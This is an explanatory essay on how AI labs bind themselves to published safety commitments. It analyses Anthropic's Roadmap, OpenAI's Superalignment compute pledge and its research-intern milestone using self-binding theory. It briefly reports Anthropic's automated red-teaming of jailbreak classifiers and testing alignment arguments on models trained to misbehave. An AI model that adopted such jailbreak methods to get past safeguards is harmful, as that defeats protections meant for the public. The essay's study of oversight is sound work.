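# How AI labs bind themselves to their own stated standards

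## What it means for an AI lab to bind itself

AI labs are the companies and research groups that train their own AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Much of what outsiders know about how these labs handle dangerous models comes from documents the labs write about themselves. In these documents, the labs promise to reach a safety goal, to hold a model back until it has passed certain tests, or to publish bad news along with good. Such a commitment is a public statement that the lab will or will not do something, made so that others can rely on it. The lab writes the rule, applies it, and in most cases also judges whether it has complied.

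The central document is the safety framework, a lab's published policy for managing severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and the AGI Readiness Policy of Magic, a start-up. METR found that all the listed policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards, such as filters,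 access limits, monitoring and protection against theft.

Labs also publish system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests and safeguards. Anthropic also issues Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models. Labs have made joint pledges to governments, such as the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024.

Three kinds of commitment recur in this material. One is the milestone, a dated public goal against which anyone can grade progress. Anthropic lists its safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described one of these goals as developing a method of attacking its own systems that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined.

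Another method is the release gate, which holds a model back until it meets stated conditions. Moving a model from one stage to the next (training, internal use, limited access, general release) is called promotion, and a gate can stand before any of these steps. Gates are usually if-then commitments: if a model reaches capability X, safeguards Y must be in place before it moves on. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well.

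The remaining kind is a standing promise to publish unwelcome results, such as a failed method, a wrong hypothesis, or a model that did worse than hoped. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to report in each Risk Report any Roadmap goals it has missed, and to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. Such a promise is most valuable when the lab makes it before the results are in. Readers who see only good news from a lab cannot tell whether there was any bad news. If the lab has to report on a fixed schedule, readers can learn something from a missing report.

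### Promises, predictions, goals, habits and duties

Safety frameworks mix several kinds of sentence, often within one paragraph, and only some of them are commitments. The examples below come from Anthropic's policy and its announcement, and from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Kind of statement | A real example | If things turn out otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" (Anthropic) | The lab broke its word |
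| Prediction | "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column" (Anthropic) | The lab was mistaken |
| Goal | "Publish a policy roadmap with concrete proposals for a 'regulatory ladder'" (Anthropic) | The lab fell short |
| Present practice | "We conduct a critical capability assessment prior to the first external deployment" (Google) | The lab changed its practice |
| Legal duty | "we address those requirements in separate compliance frameworks" (Anthropic) | The lab may have broken the law |

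The "right column" in the prediction sets out the standard Anthropic thinks every leading developer should meet. For chemical and biological weapons, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but says it cannot guarantee it. In the legal example, "those requirements" are the ones in laws such as California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish a framework for catastrophic risk and would still bind Anthropic if it deleted the sentence.

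It is hard to tell whether a lab has bound itself when it states a standard as a description of present practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives its central release gate as "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. Read strictly, that describes what OpenAI does at the time of writing. But OpenAI's own announcement uses the word "must" for the same gate, and the framework refers to building confidence that the company is "meeting our commitments", so an outsider could fairly take the gate as a promise. In a later post, however, OpenAI described the framework as "a guide" for identifying progress in capability and planning what the company would do, and a company can depart from a guide without breaking a promise.

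Anthropic labels its statements more carefully, but readers still have to check the verbs to tell commitments from expectations. On chemical and biological weapons, it commits that it "will maintain or improve" its current protections, warns that specifics may change, and then says what it expects. It calls its Roadmap entries "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it lists recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following on its own. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks the labs' safety practices, had asked labs to explain their plans for various situations and to distinguish those explanations from binding commitments.

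### Why anyone would tie their own hands

Self-binding means arranging matters now so that breaking one's own rule later is impossible or carries a penalty. The usual example is Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship comes within earshot. Having more options is normally better than having fewer, but according to the political theorist Jon Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and time inconsistency, where the plan that was best beforehand stops being the best choice once the moment arrives. They can remove an option, penalize it, delay access to it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists.

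A lab can foresee a day when it has a finished model, waiting customers and ambiguous safety test results, and when a rival may have launched the week before. What its leaders prefer on that day may differ from what they prefer now. Procrastination is another danger, and Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) counts the urge to put off unpleasant tasks among the temptations that people precommit against. Anthropic gives much the same reason for its Roadmap. Safety work needs several departments to cooperate and can run against "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", so Anthropic wants a forcing function, a public goal that makes a company put effort into work it would otherwise postpone.

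A company, however, is not one person. In his *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), Elster reports that a remark by the historian Jens Arup Seip changed his mind about constitutions: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. He points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears.

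*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes how a public policy helped Anthropic's leadership direct its own staff. Holden Karnofsky helped METR devise such policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its own. To make its models resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, Anthropic needed help from busy people in many departments, some of whom had their own ideas about what was dangerous. A public policy backed by the leadership settled the argument. Anthropic also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that legislators would draw on it. The leadership was therefore binding its staff and, it hoped, its competitors, but it is less clear that it was binding itself. Ulysses was bound because his crew had orders to ignore him when he begged for release, and a chief executive is in that position only if somebody else has the power to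 refuse a request to set the policy aside.

A binding rule can help even a policymaker who doesn't suffer from weak will. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a policymaker with fixed goals and full knowledge can do worse by choosing the best action afresh each time than by following a rule. Its simplest example is a flood plain where the government would rather nobody built. The government announces that it will build no dams there, but people know that once houses stand, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build the houses, and the army engineers then build dams and levees.

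In the two-period version, π₁ and π₂ are the policies chosen in each period, x₁ and x₂ are what everyone else does, and S measures how well things go. People in period 1 act on what they expect later, so x₁ depends on π₂ through a function X₁; x₂ likewise follows from earlier events and policy through a function X₂. When period 2 arrives, x₁ is history. A policymaker who then picks the best available π₂ satisfies

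∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan, worked out in advance, satisfies a condition with an extra term:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier decisions, which they made anticipating it. The term is zero only if those decisions did not depend on the later policy or made no difference to the outcome. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when policymakers are not short-sighted. The later policymaker may weigh the entire future correctly and still have no reason to honour expectations that people have already acted on.

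For a lab, period 1 is when a researcher decides whether to take a job there, or a legislator decides whether a law can wait. Period 2 is when the model is ready. By then the researcher has taken the job and the legislative session is over, so the lab's best choice no longer depends on them. One reader, replying to Karnofsky under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, claimed that this had happened, and that people had made career decisions on the understanding that Anthropic would pause if danger passed a threshold. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

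The same logic gives a lab a selfish reason to want its promises to hold. Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. If a government can always create some jobs by letting prices rise faster than people expect, people will come to expect it, and the country ends up with higher inflation and no extra jobs. Likewise, a lab that everyone expects to drop its rules under pressure gets no trust for having them. The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the right to be sued is the power to make a promise. People will lend to a company, or sign a contract with it, because they can take it to court. A lab that makes a voluntary commitment asks for similar trust, but people usually can't take it to court for breaking that commitment.

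### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it, even if it is false. Cheap talk can still inform the listener when both want the same thing, but it is weak evidence when the speaker gains from being believed, as a lab does when it tells regulators that it will be careful.

Keeping a commitment can take money and work, but the commitment binds a lab only if breaking it would harm the lab. Anthropic's stronger safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, required building classifiers (programs that screen what goes into and comes out of a model), running them cheaply enough for everyday use, handling complaints when they blocked harmless requests, and getting partner companies that serve the models to run them too. That spending is decent evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, but it does not stop the company from switching the classifiers off next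 year.

A lab can also keep a promise for years because nothing tests it. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's unconditional commitments in the 2026 policy as "relatively modest", giving the example of its promise to keep the ASL-3 protections, which were already in place. Keeping that promise is little evidence of what the company would do if a rule blocked a major launch.

Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (2025) that companies take the reputational stakes of voluntary commitments seriously, and that a widely shared voluntary practice can later help a court decide whether a company was negligent. But he also finds that a company can currently withdraw from a commitment at any time and for any reason, with minimal immediate repercussions, and perhaps none if governments and the public are not paying attention. His example is Google,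 which renounced AI for weapons and surveillance in 2018 after employee protests and formally dropped the pledge in early 2025.

### Four tests of a commitment

This suggests four questions to ask about any commitment: is its content exact, can outsiders see whether the lab kept it, does the lab face consequences for breaking it, and is it hard to amend? Unlike most release gates, Anthropic's promise of a Risk Report every three to six months does well on the first two questions, since anyone can check whether a report came out on time.

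OpenAI's and Google's gates are worded so loosely that it is hard to say what a breach would look like. OpenAI's depends on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Google's gate depends on whether the remaining risk is at an "acceptable level", and in judging this Google may consider whether other companies' public models are as capable and less protected. For security, Google recommends a level for each threshold, but a model can also pass if Google otherwise assesses its security as adequate.

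Vague wording is not always evasion, because a lab can write an exact rule about a date far more easily than one about danger. Anthropic began with fairly definite thresholds and found them much more ambiguous in use than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company's threshold for AI that automates AI research has had three wordings in 2026 alone, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

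Even when a rule is exact, a lab can break it in private. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log of policy changes that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It also reported that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. An outsider probably could not have discovered either lapse. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also shows how much depends on the lab's willingness to disclose. Williams and Freund make the same complaint about the newer Roadmap and Risk Reports, because Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The company has promised a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its judgements were right.

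Karnofsky writes that the original idea never required ironclad commitments, only that falling short of a declared standard would be embarrassing. In his experience, when Anthropic falls short, the company looks bad, its leaders are annoyed and performance reviews reflect it. He thinks this is still a strong incentive, though weaker than the threat of having to stop training new models. But it assumes that the leaders want the standard met. If they are the ones tempted to breach it, their annoyance and the performance reviews no longer act as deterrents, leaving only embarrassment in front of outsiders and the lab's own staff.

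A lab can also avoid breaching a rule by changing it first. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it need not give advance notice. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, many of them minor. Google also states that it may change its approach over time. The LessWrong objectors thought the power to amend defeated the purpose of a commitment. One of them told Anthropic's defenders that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

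### A small model

A few symbols show how the tests interact. Let G be what the lab gains by breaking its promise, p the chance that anyone notices, F the cost to the lab if they do, and A the cost of openly amending the rule. Cheating then has an expected cost of pF. The promise holds only if

G < pF and G < A

Suppose a lab would gain G = 4 by breaking its rule, with a probability p = 0.5 of incurring a penalty F = 10. The expected penalty is 5, which is more than the gain, so the lab keeps the rule. But if it would lose only A = 1 by amending the rule, it can amend it, take the gain of 4 and end up 3 ahead without breaching anything. These numbers are invented, and the table varies them.

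| G | p | F | pF | A | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | Amends the rule, net gain 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | Keeps the promise |
| 4 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 6 | Cheats, expected net gain 2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 6 | Cheats, expected net gain 3 |

A lab that abandons a rule will break it or amend it, whichever carries the smaller expected penalty. Exact wording and outside visibility raise p, since nobody can catch a breach of a rule they cannot interpret or observe. But once amending carries the smaller penalty, raising p or F further does not restrain the lab any more. Better monitoring and harsher criticism of breaches would then lead to more amendments, and a lab's record of never having broken its policy would be weak evidence of how much the policy restrained it. The bottom row has the same rule and penalties as the second, but twice the temptation, say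 because a rival has pulled ahead. That increase may be enough to make a lab break a promise it kept last year, even if its character has not changed.

Anthropic's late evaluations are a small, real example of the choice between breaking a rule and amending it. The company overran a three-month evaluation interval by three days. It reported the overrun and, in the same update, lengthened the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed tests. The longer interval may well have been the better rule, but the amendment was also easy for the company to make.

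The model leaves out timing, which affects A considerably. Karnofsky argues that rewriting a policy at the last possible moment would look much worse than a principled revision made earlier, and he gives this as one reason not to wait. If he is right, A rises as the temptation approaches, so a lab that expects a rule to constrain it soon has a strong reason to amend the rule early, while the change still looks routine. The model also treats the lab as a single rational actor. Employees who believe in a rule may resign or protest over an amendment as readily as over a breach, so their reaction belongs in both A and F.

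### The case against rigid promises

A binding promise is good only if the rule is good, and a lab writing rules for models that do not yet exist may easily get them wrong. Karnofsky argues that rigid commitments make it harder for a lab to do the wrong thing later if it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it foresaw the future badly. In the model's terms, G may be a gain to everyone.

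Karnofsky uses Anthropic's old policy as an example. It pushed the company to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and in particular to limit how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous security repairs that would have helped against many more kinds of attack. He adds that when people find a rule unreasonable, they follow its letter and forget its purpose, and they may come to resent safety work in general.

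His more troubling point is that a rigid rule can bias how a lab interprets evidence. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow its work unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but the incentive works against the hope that a larger penalty makes a promise safer. Instead of secretly breaking its rule, a lab facing a very large F can read ambiguous test results in the convenient way, perhaps without noticing, and then there is no breach for anyone to detect.

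Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the 2026 rewrite but later accepted a version of this argument. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice". This is a fair defence of replacing an empty promise, but it doesn't help those who relied on the promise while it stood. A lab that accepts the argument too readily can also use it to justify dropping any rule that becomes burdensome.

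Better drafting can avoid some rigidity. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* (2003) points out that a rule need not prescribe the same action in all circumstances. "No flood relief, period" is a rule, but so is a plan that sets out in advance different responses to different situations. If-then commitments are rules of the second kind. AI Lab Watch recommends them because people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and those who doubt that a warning sign will ever appear can still agree on what to do if one does. This approach doesn't work when nobody can list the situations in advance or tell which one has occurred, as Anthropic found with biology.

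Karnofsky offers a standard for those cases: "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every policy hard to change for any reason. In the model, that means a low A for an amendment that corrects a mistake and a high A for one that only removes an obstacle. The two can look identical on paper, since a lab under pressure will describe the obstacle as a mistake and may believe it. If the lab's board decides which kind an amendment is, A is only as high as the directors are willing to set it, and they answer for the company's success as well as its safety.

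## Public milestones and dated safety goals

An if-then commitment can go years without taking effect if no model reaches its threshold, but a milestone is due on a set date, when anyone can ask to see the result.

A public deadline is meant to make a company start work early, partly because managers don't want to explain a miss to journalists, customers and their own staff. But much of the pressure may come from inside the company, since many of the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap depend on several departments at once. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's old policy worked mainly because all staff knew which goals the leadership had publicly backed, so anyone who endangered one met resistance and might see the matter escalated. If the company has announced a system for January, the team building it can also use that date to argue for engineers and computing power, and a manager who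 refuses shares the blame for a miss.

Staff also have to believe that they can reach the goal. Anthropic's work against jailbreaks was hard but feasible. The old policy's next level of protection probably meant keeping model weights safe from state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing development or nearly pausing it, so the work lost its urgency. He says that he runs a faster five kilometres when he tries for a personal record than when he tries for a world record. When Anthropic wrote the Roadmap, it therefore asked who would have to work on each goal and whether those people thought it was feasible. This probably motivates staff better, but it also gives them a say in how hard their own goals are.

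### Output, effort and resources

Dated goals differ in what the lab promises. With an output goal, it promises that something will exist, or perform at a stated level, by the date. With an effort goal, it promises only to start or carry out some work. With a resource goal, it promises only to spend a stated amount of money, staff time or computing power.

A lab can miss an output goal through bad luck, because research may fail however hard people try. A missed resource goal is better evidence of the lab's priorities, because the lab controls its own spending and has usually chosen to miss the goal. Outsiders can read a published report, but they can't see how a lab divides its chips among teams, so they learn whether it met a resource goal mostly from leaks. Effort goals are the easiest to meet, and meeting one shows little about whether the work succeeded.

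The effect of a public deadline also depends on whether the goal concerns safety or capability. Customers and investors already reward a lab for more capable models, so a public date for one adds little pressure and serves mainly as a forecast. Safety work competes with product launches for the same engineers and chips, so a public deadline for it can change what the company does.

### Anthropic's Roadmap, February to October 2026

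Anthropic set its first Roadmap goals on February 19, 2026. It logs every change, and its archive page, *Previous goals*, keeps the old wordings beside the new. The table covers the goals Anthropic had closed by October 19 and splits the security projects into their parts. The last column is a judgement based on what Anthropic has made public.

| Goal and first target date | Original wording | Changes | Outcome | Could an outsider grade it? |
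|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention, April 1 | "write a comprehensive internal report", then set a new goal or announce that there would be none | None | Report finished March 29; on May 5 Anthropic announced no successor goal | Only the announcement, since the report is internal |
| Launch of "moonshot" security research, April 1 | Have "selected and begun 1-3 project(s)" and set further goals | None | On April 2 Anthropic reported that it had begun two | Partly: the choice of projects is public, the work is not |
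| Extreme-security research environment, phase 1, May 15 | "an inventory of needed components and preliminary analysis of costs and timelines" | Moved on May 5 to September 30 | Anthropic says it "broadly achieved the substantive components" | No |
| Provable inference, September 30 | "develop a prototype" that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights | Renamed "inference verification" in October | Anthropic says it broadly achieved this in full | No |
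| Roadmap for policymakers, July 1 | "develop and share a set of ambitious policy proposals" | None | Anthropic counted its Advanced AI Framework, dated June | Yes for publication; "ambitious" is a matter of opinion |
| Internal red-teaming, January 1, 2027 | A method that "matches or exceeds the current collective abilities" of bug bounty participants | None | Completed October 6 | Only from Anthropic's summary figures |
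| Upholding Claude's Constitution, October 1 | Keep the public text current, check training data against it and assess models' alignment | Publication deadline reworded July 10 | Retired October 19, with some work less extensive than planned | Partly: the text and assessments are public, the training data is not |

The best result came from the goal on red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In February, Anthropic was only moderately confident that its own method could match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find jailbreaks through its bug bounty. By October it had an automated system, which it compared with bounties it had run between April 20 and September 11 on the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The comparison covered 8 questions on each of 3 generations of classifier, or 24 pairs. The system beat the best human entry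 on 23 and tied it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

This is a real result, delivered nearly three months early and measured against a standard Anthropic had published in advance. However, these are not 24 independent trials, because the same 8 questions recur with each generation of classifier. The February goal also covered chemical weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic's stated test was whether its findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's. Beating the best entry on each question supports that claim but doesn't settle it, since a crowd may find many different weaknesses while one system finds a single strong one. Anthropic made the judgement itself and said a fuller account would follow.

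Anthropic postponed the security project to free resources for other work, not because the project had failed. It had planned to work out by May 15 what it would need to run its research under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical controls. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date back four and a half months to put those resources into "Leveling up across the board", a long list of smaller security improvements due in July 2027. Anthropic argued that this would do more for safety. It may well be right, since Karnofsky had worried that the company was neglecting such improvements, but outsiders can't check because they don't know how much the delay sped them up. By the new date, Anthropic had gone beyond listing what it would need and built a prototype, but it had not focused on the physical controls. Until Anthropic corrected a typing error on July 29, the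 Roadmap's main text gave the new deadline as September 15 and its log gave September 30.

Anthropic's data retention goal was to report on which customers should be able to have the company keep none of their data, a policy that protects privacy but makes misuse harder to detect. It finished the report three days early. It then decided not to set a new dated goal because, it said, it had begun a major project on the subject and other internal processes would supply the pressure. If so, the original goal served its purpose. But the report isn't public, and without a new goal, people outside Anthropic have no date by which to expect a change in practice.

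The closest thing in the record to a miss is the goal for publishing Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The February wording gave the company 90 days from "relevant internal updates" to publish the current text. In July, Anthropic changed the starting point to the deployment of a model trained on the updated text, and called this a clarification. Read literally, the two wordings can set very different deadlines. If Anthropic changed the internal text on day 0 and deployed a model trained on it on day 120, the old wording would require publication by day 90 and the new wording by day 210.

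After the October 1 date passed, Anthropic reported that it had kept the Constitution public and current, and that every recent system card used evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It said it had tested its alignment arguments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also checked a sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. It then retired the goal without marking it as met or missed. Anthropic did the interpretability work, in which it had expressed only moderate confidence, but fell short on the rest of the alignment assessments, in which it had expressed high confidence.

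The policy goal is easier to inspect because anyone can read the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026) and decide whether it is ambitious. The framework proposes that governments require developers to test their most capable models, engage outside evaluators, and disclose risks and incidents. It also proposes that governments invest in resilience against biological and cyber attacks. By October, Anthropic itself saw that the framework concentrated on dangerous deployments and did not address the speed of AI development. It set a new goal on that subject for January 15, 2027, and another for a proposal on embedded evaluators, who get access close to an employee's, by December 15, 2026. Three goals from the May version of the Roadmap also remain open: the security improvements, automated investigation of attacks, and central monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company. The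 last two are due January 1, 2027.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set both a resource goal and an output goal. The company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Its new Superalignment team would lead the work and aimed to solve the core technical problems in that time. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in an AXRP podcast interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI set an unusually demanding test, counting the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced the machine learning and safety community. Few of the goals in Anthropic's Roadmap give outsiders a similar role in judging success.

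The company disbanded the team in May 2024, about three years before the deadline. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised amount. They said that OpenAI gave the team a far smaller allocation in its regular quarterly reviews of compute budgets, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. The pledge did not oblige the people allocating chips to give the team more. Sutskever, the team's strongest advocate, stopped working at OpenAI after he joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. One source said the shortage had begun before that.

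OpenAI's 20% compute pledge could be read in several ways. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a token amount at first and most of it at the end. A team that received 1% in its first year could be far behind or on schedule, depending on the reading. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the alignment problem, not strictly to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could try to count alignment work done elsewhere in the company toward the 20%.

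Later reporting makes the generous readings hard to believe. In *OpenAI #16*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at 1 to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. These figures are shares of OpenAI's total compute, while its 20% promise covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023. But if the total had doubled since then, 2% of it would equal only 4% of the July 2023 amount. The total would have had to grow tenfold for 2% of it to meet the promise.

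According to the same investigation, when Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes the researchers' belief that it kept the better hardware for profitable work. Most of the sources in both investigations are anonymous, but Leike said publicly when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He later called the announcement "a pretty effective retention tool". If it was, researchers stayed at OpenAI partly because of the promise, and once they had stayed, the company had little reason to keep it. This is the problem Kydland and Prescott described.

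### The automated research intern

In October 2025 Altman announced two capability goals for OpenAI, an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes his explanation for making the dates public, which was that the company might "totally fail" but the potential impact was so great that the public should know.

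OpenAI declared on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its intern milestone. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. For each workday of human labour, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays.

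These figures show heavy use, but they are weaker evidence that the agents do an intern's job. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 days as research output, but OpenAI was counting running time. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment adds a full workday to the count. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the number more cautiously, as the amount of work handed to agents rather than the number of researchers they could replace. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown too.

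Success rates bear more directly on the claim. OpenAI found that they had generally risen between January and July. However, in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. That is compatible with "under human direction", as interns need help too. But the definition also covers tasks of several days, and these would take a day at most. OpenAI did not say what success rate would count as reaching the goal, so readers cannot tell from the figures how borderline its judgment was. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave the milestone only a 43% chance under a stricter definition that required the system to be "autonomous".

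The intern goal resembles the Superalignment goal. In 2023 OpenAI planned to work on alignment by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and running it at great scale. In 2026 it pointed out that an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. A company can therefore present much the same system as a safety milestone or a capability milestone, depending on what it says it will use the system for. In the September post, OpenAI gave a date for the automated researcher but none for the alignment work, and admitted that it could not assume alignment would keep pace. On the same day its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that scaling "has to be constrained by our confidence in safety". A company that follows that advice may have to miss its own capability date, and missing it would then be the responsible outcome.

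### When the lab marks its own work

Gear Live complained in *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. Williams and Freund had objected to Anthropic's Roadmap on similar grounds, and thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a good argument under its policy. Anthropic does at least keep the superseded wordings, so outsiders can discover that the 90-day clock had moved. A lab could go further with fairly little effort by publishing the pass mark together with the goal and letting somebody else apply it. OpenAI's 2023 footnote was a step in that direction, though it named no particular judges and the team disbanded before it could be judged.

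A lab that grades itself will also be tempted to choose easy goals. Anthropic set the two goals due on April 1 only 41 days in advance and was "highly confident" of meeting both, and they amounted to starting some projects and writing a report. Both were meant as first steps, so they may have been sensible, but meeting them was weak evidence of anything. The new goal on the pace of AI development is even easier to meet, because Anthropic can publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. That wording still requires Anthropic to publish something, and it avoids pressure to release a bad proposal just to meet the deadline.

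A lab that sets ambitious goals should miss some of them. A lab with seven goals and an independent 70% chance of meeting each will meet all seven only about 8% of the time (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). If the chance is 95% for each, it will meet all seven about 70% of the time. A perfect record therefore suggests that the goals were easy or that the lab changed the hard ones along the way. Anthropic's record is short and not quite perfect, but it has yet to log a goal as missed. Its successes would be more believable if it occasionally said plainly that it had missed a goal.

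Harder goals bring a different problem, known as Goodhart's law. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure, because people find ways to raise the number that don't serve its purpose. OpenAI's researchers could increase agent workdays by leaving more agents running, and the company warns that the figures easiest to collect are hard to interpret. Anthropic could tune its red-teaming system to the eight bounty questions, while a real attacker would ask different ones. There is no sign that it did, and testing the system on new questions would be a simple way to check. It is harder to judge Anthropic's decision to discontinue its check on training data. Running the check forever just to satisfy a Roadmap entry would have been pointless, but a check for rare corruption should find nothing most of the time, so two clean results don't show that Anthropic can do without it.

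To address worries about revision, Anthropic says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". This lets it change goals as it learns, and a company that finds a better use for its security engineers should be free to move them. But it is hard to tell inability from choice, since most goals become unachievable once the company reassigns the staff working on them. When Anthropic delayed the security project, it cited a change of priorities, which its promise permits. OpenAI could have said the same each time it refused the Superalignment team more chips. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic announced the change before the deadline, gave a reason, named the work that would benefit and reported back in the autumn. Its employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust also receive the Roadmap without redactions, so they can judge much better than the public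 whether the stated reason was the real one.

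## Release gates and promotion criteria: how they are built

A release gate is only as good as the process for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to hold back. OpenAI published most of its process in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which it said in August 2026 it would revise.

### One model at the gate

OpenAI chooses which dangers to track long before a given model exists. It tracks a danger only if it sees a plausible way for it to cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the model ability that would create the danger. The harm must be one that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not cause, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

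Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Persuasion did not, so in 2025 OpenAI moved it out of the framework and into its other policies. Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later and added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

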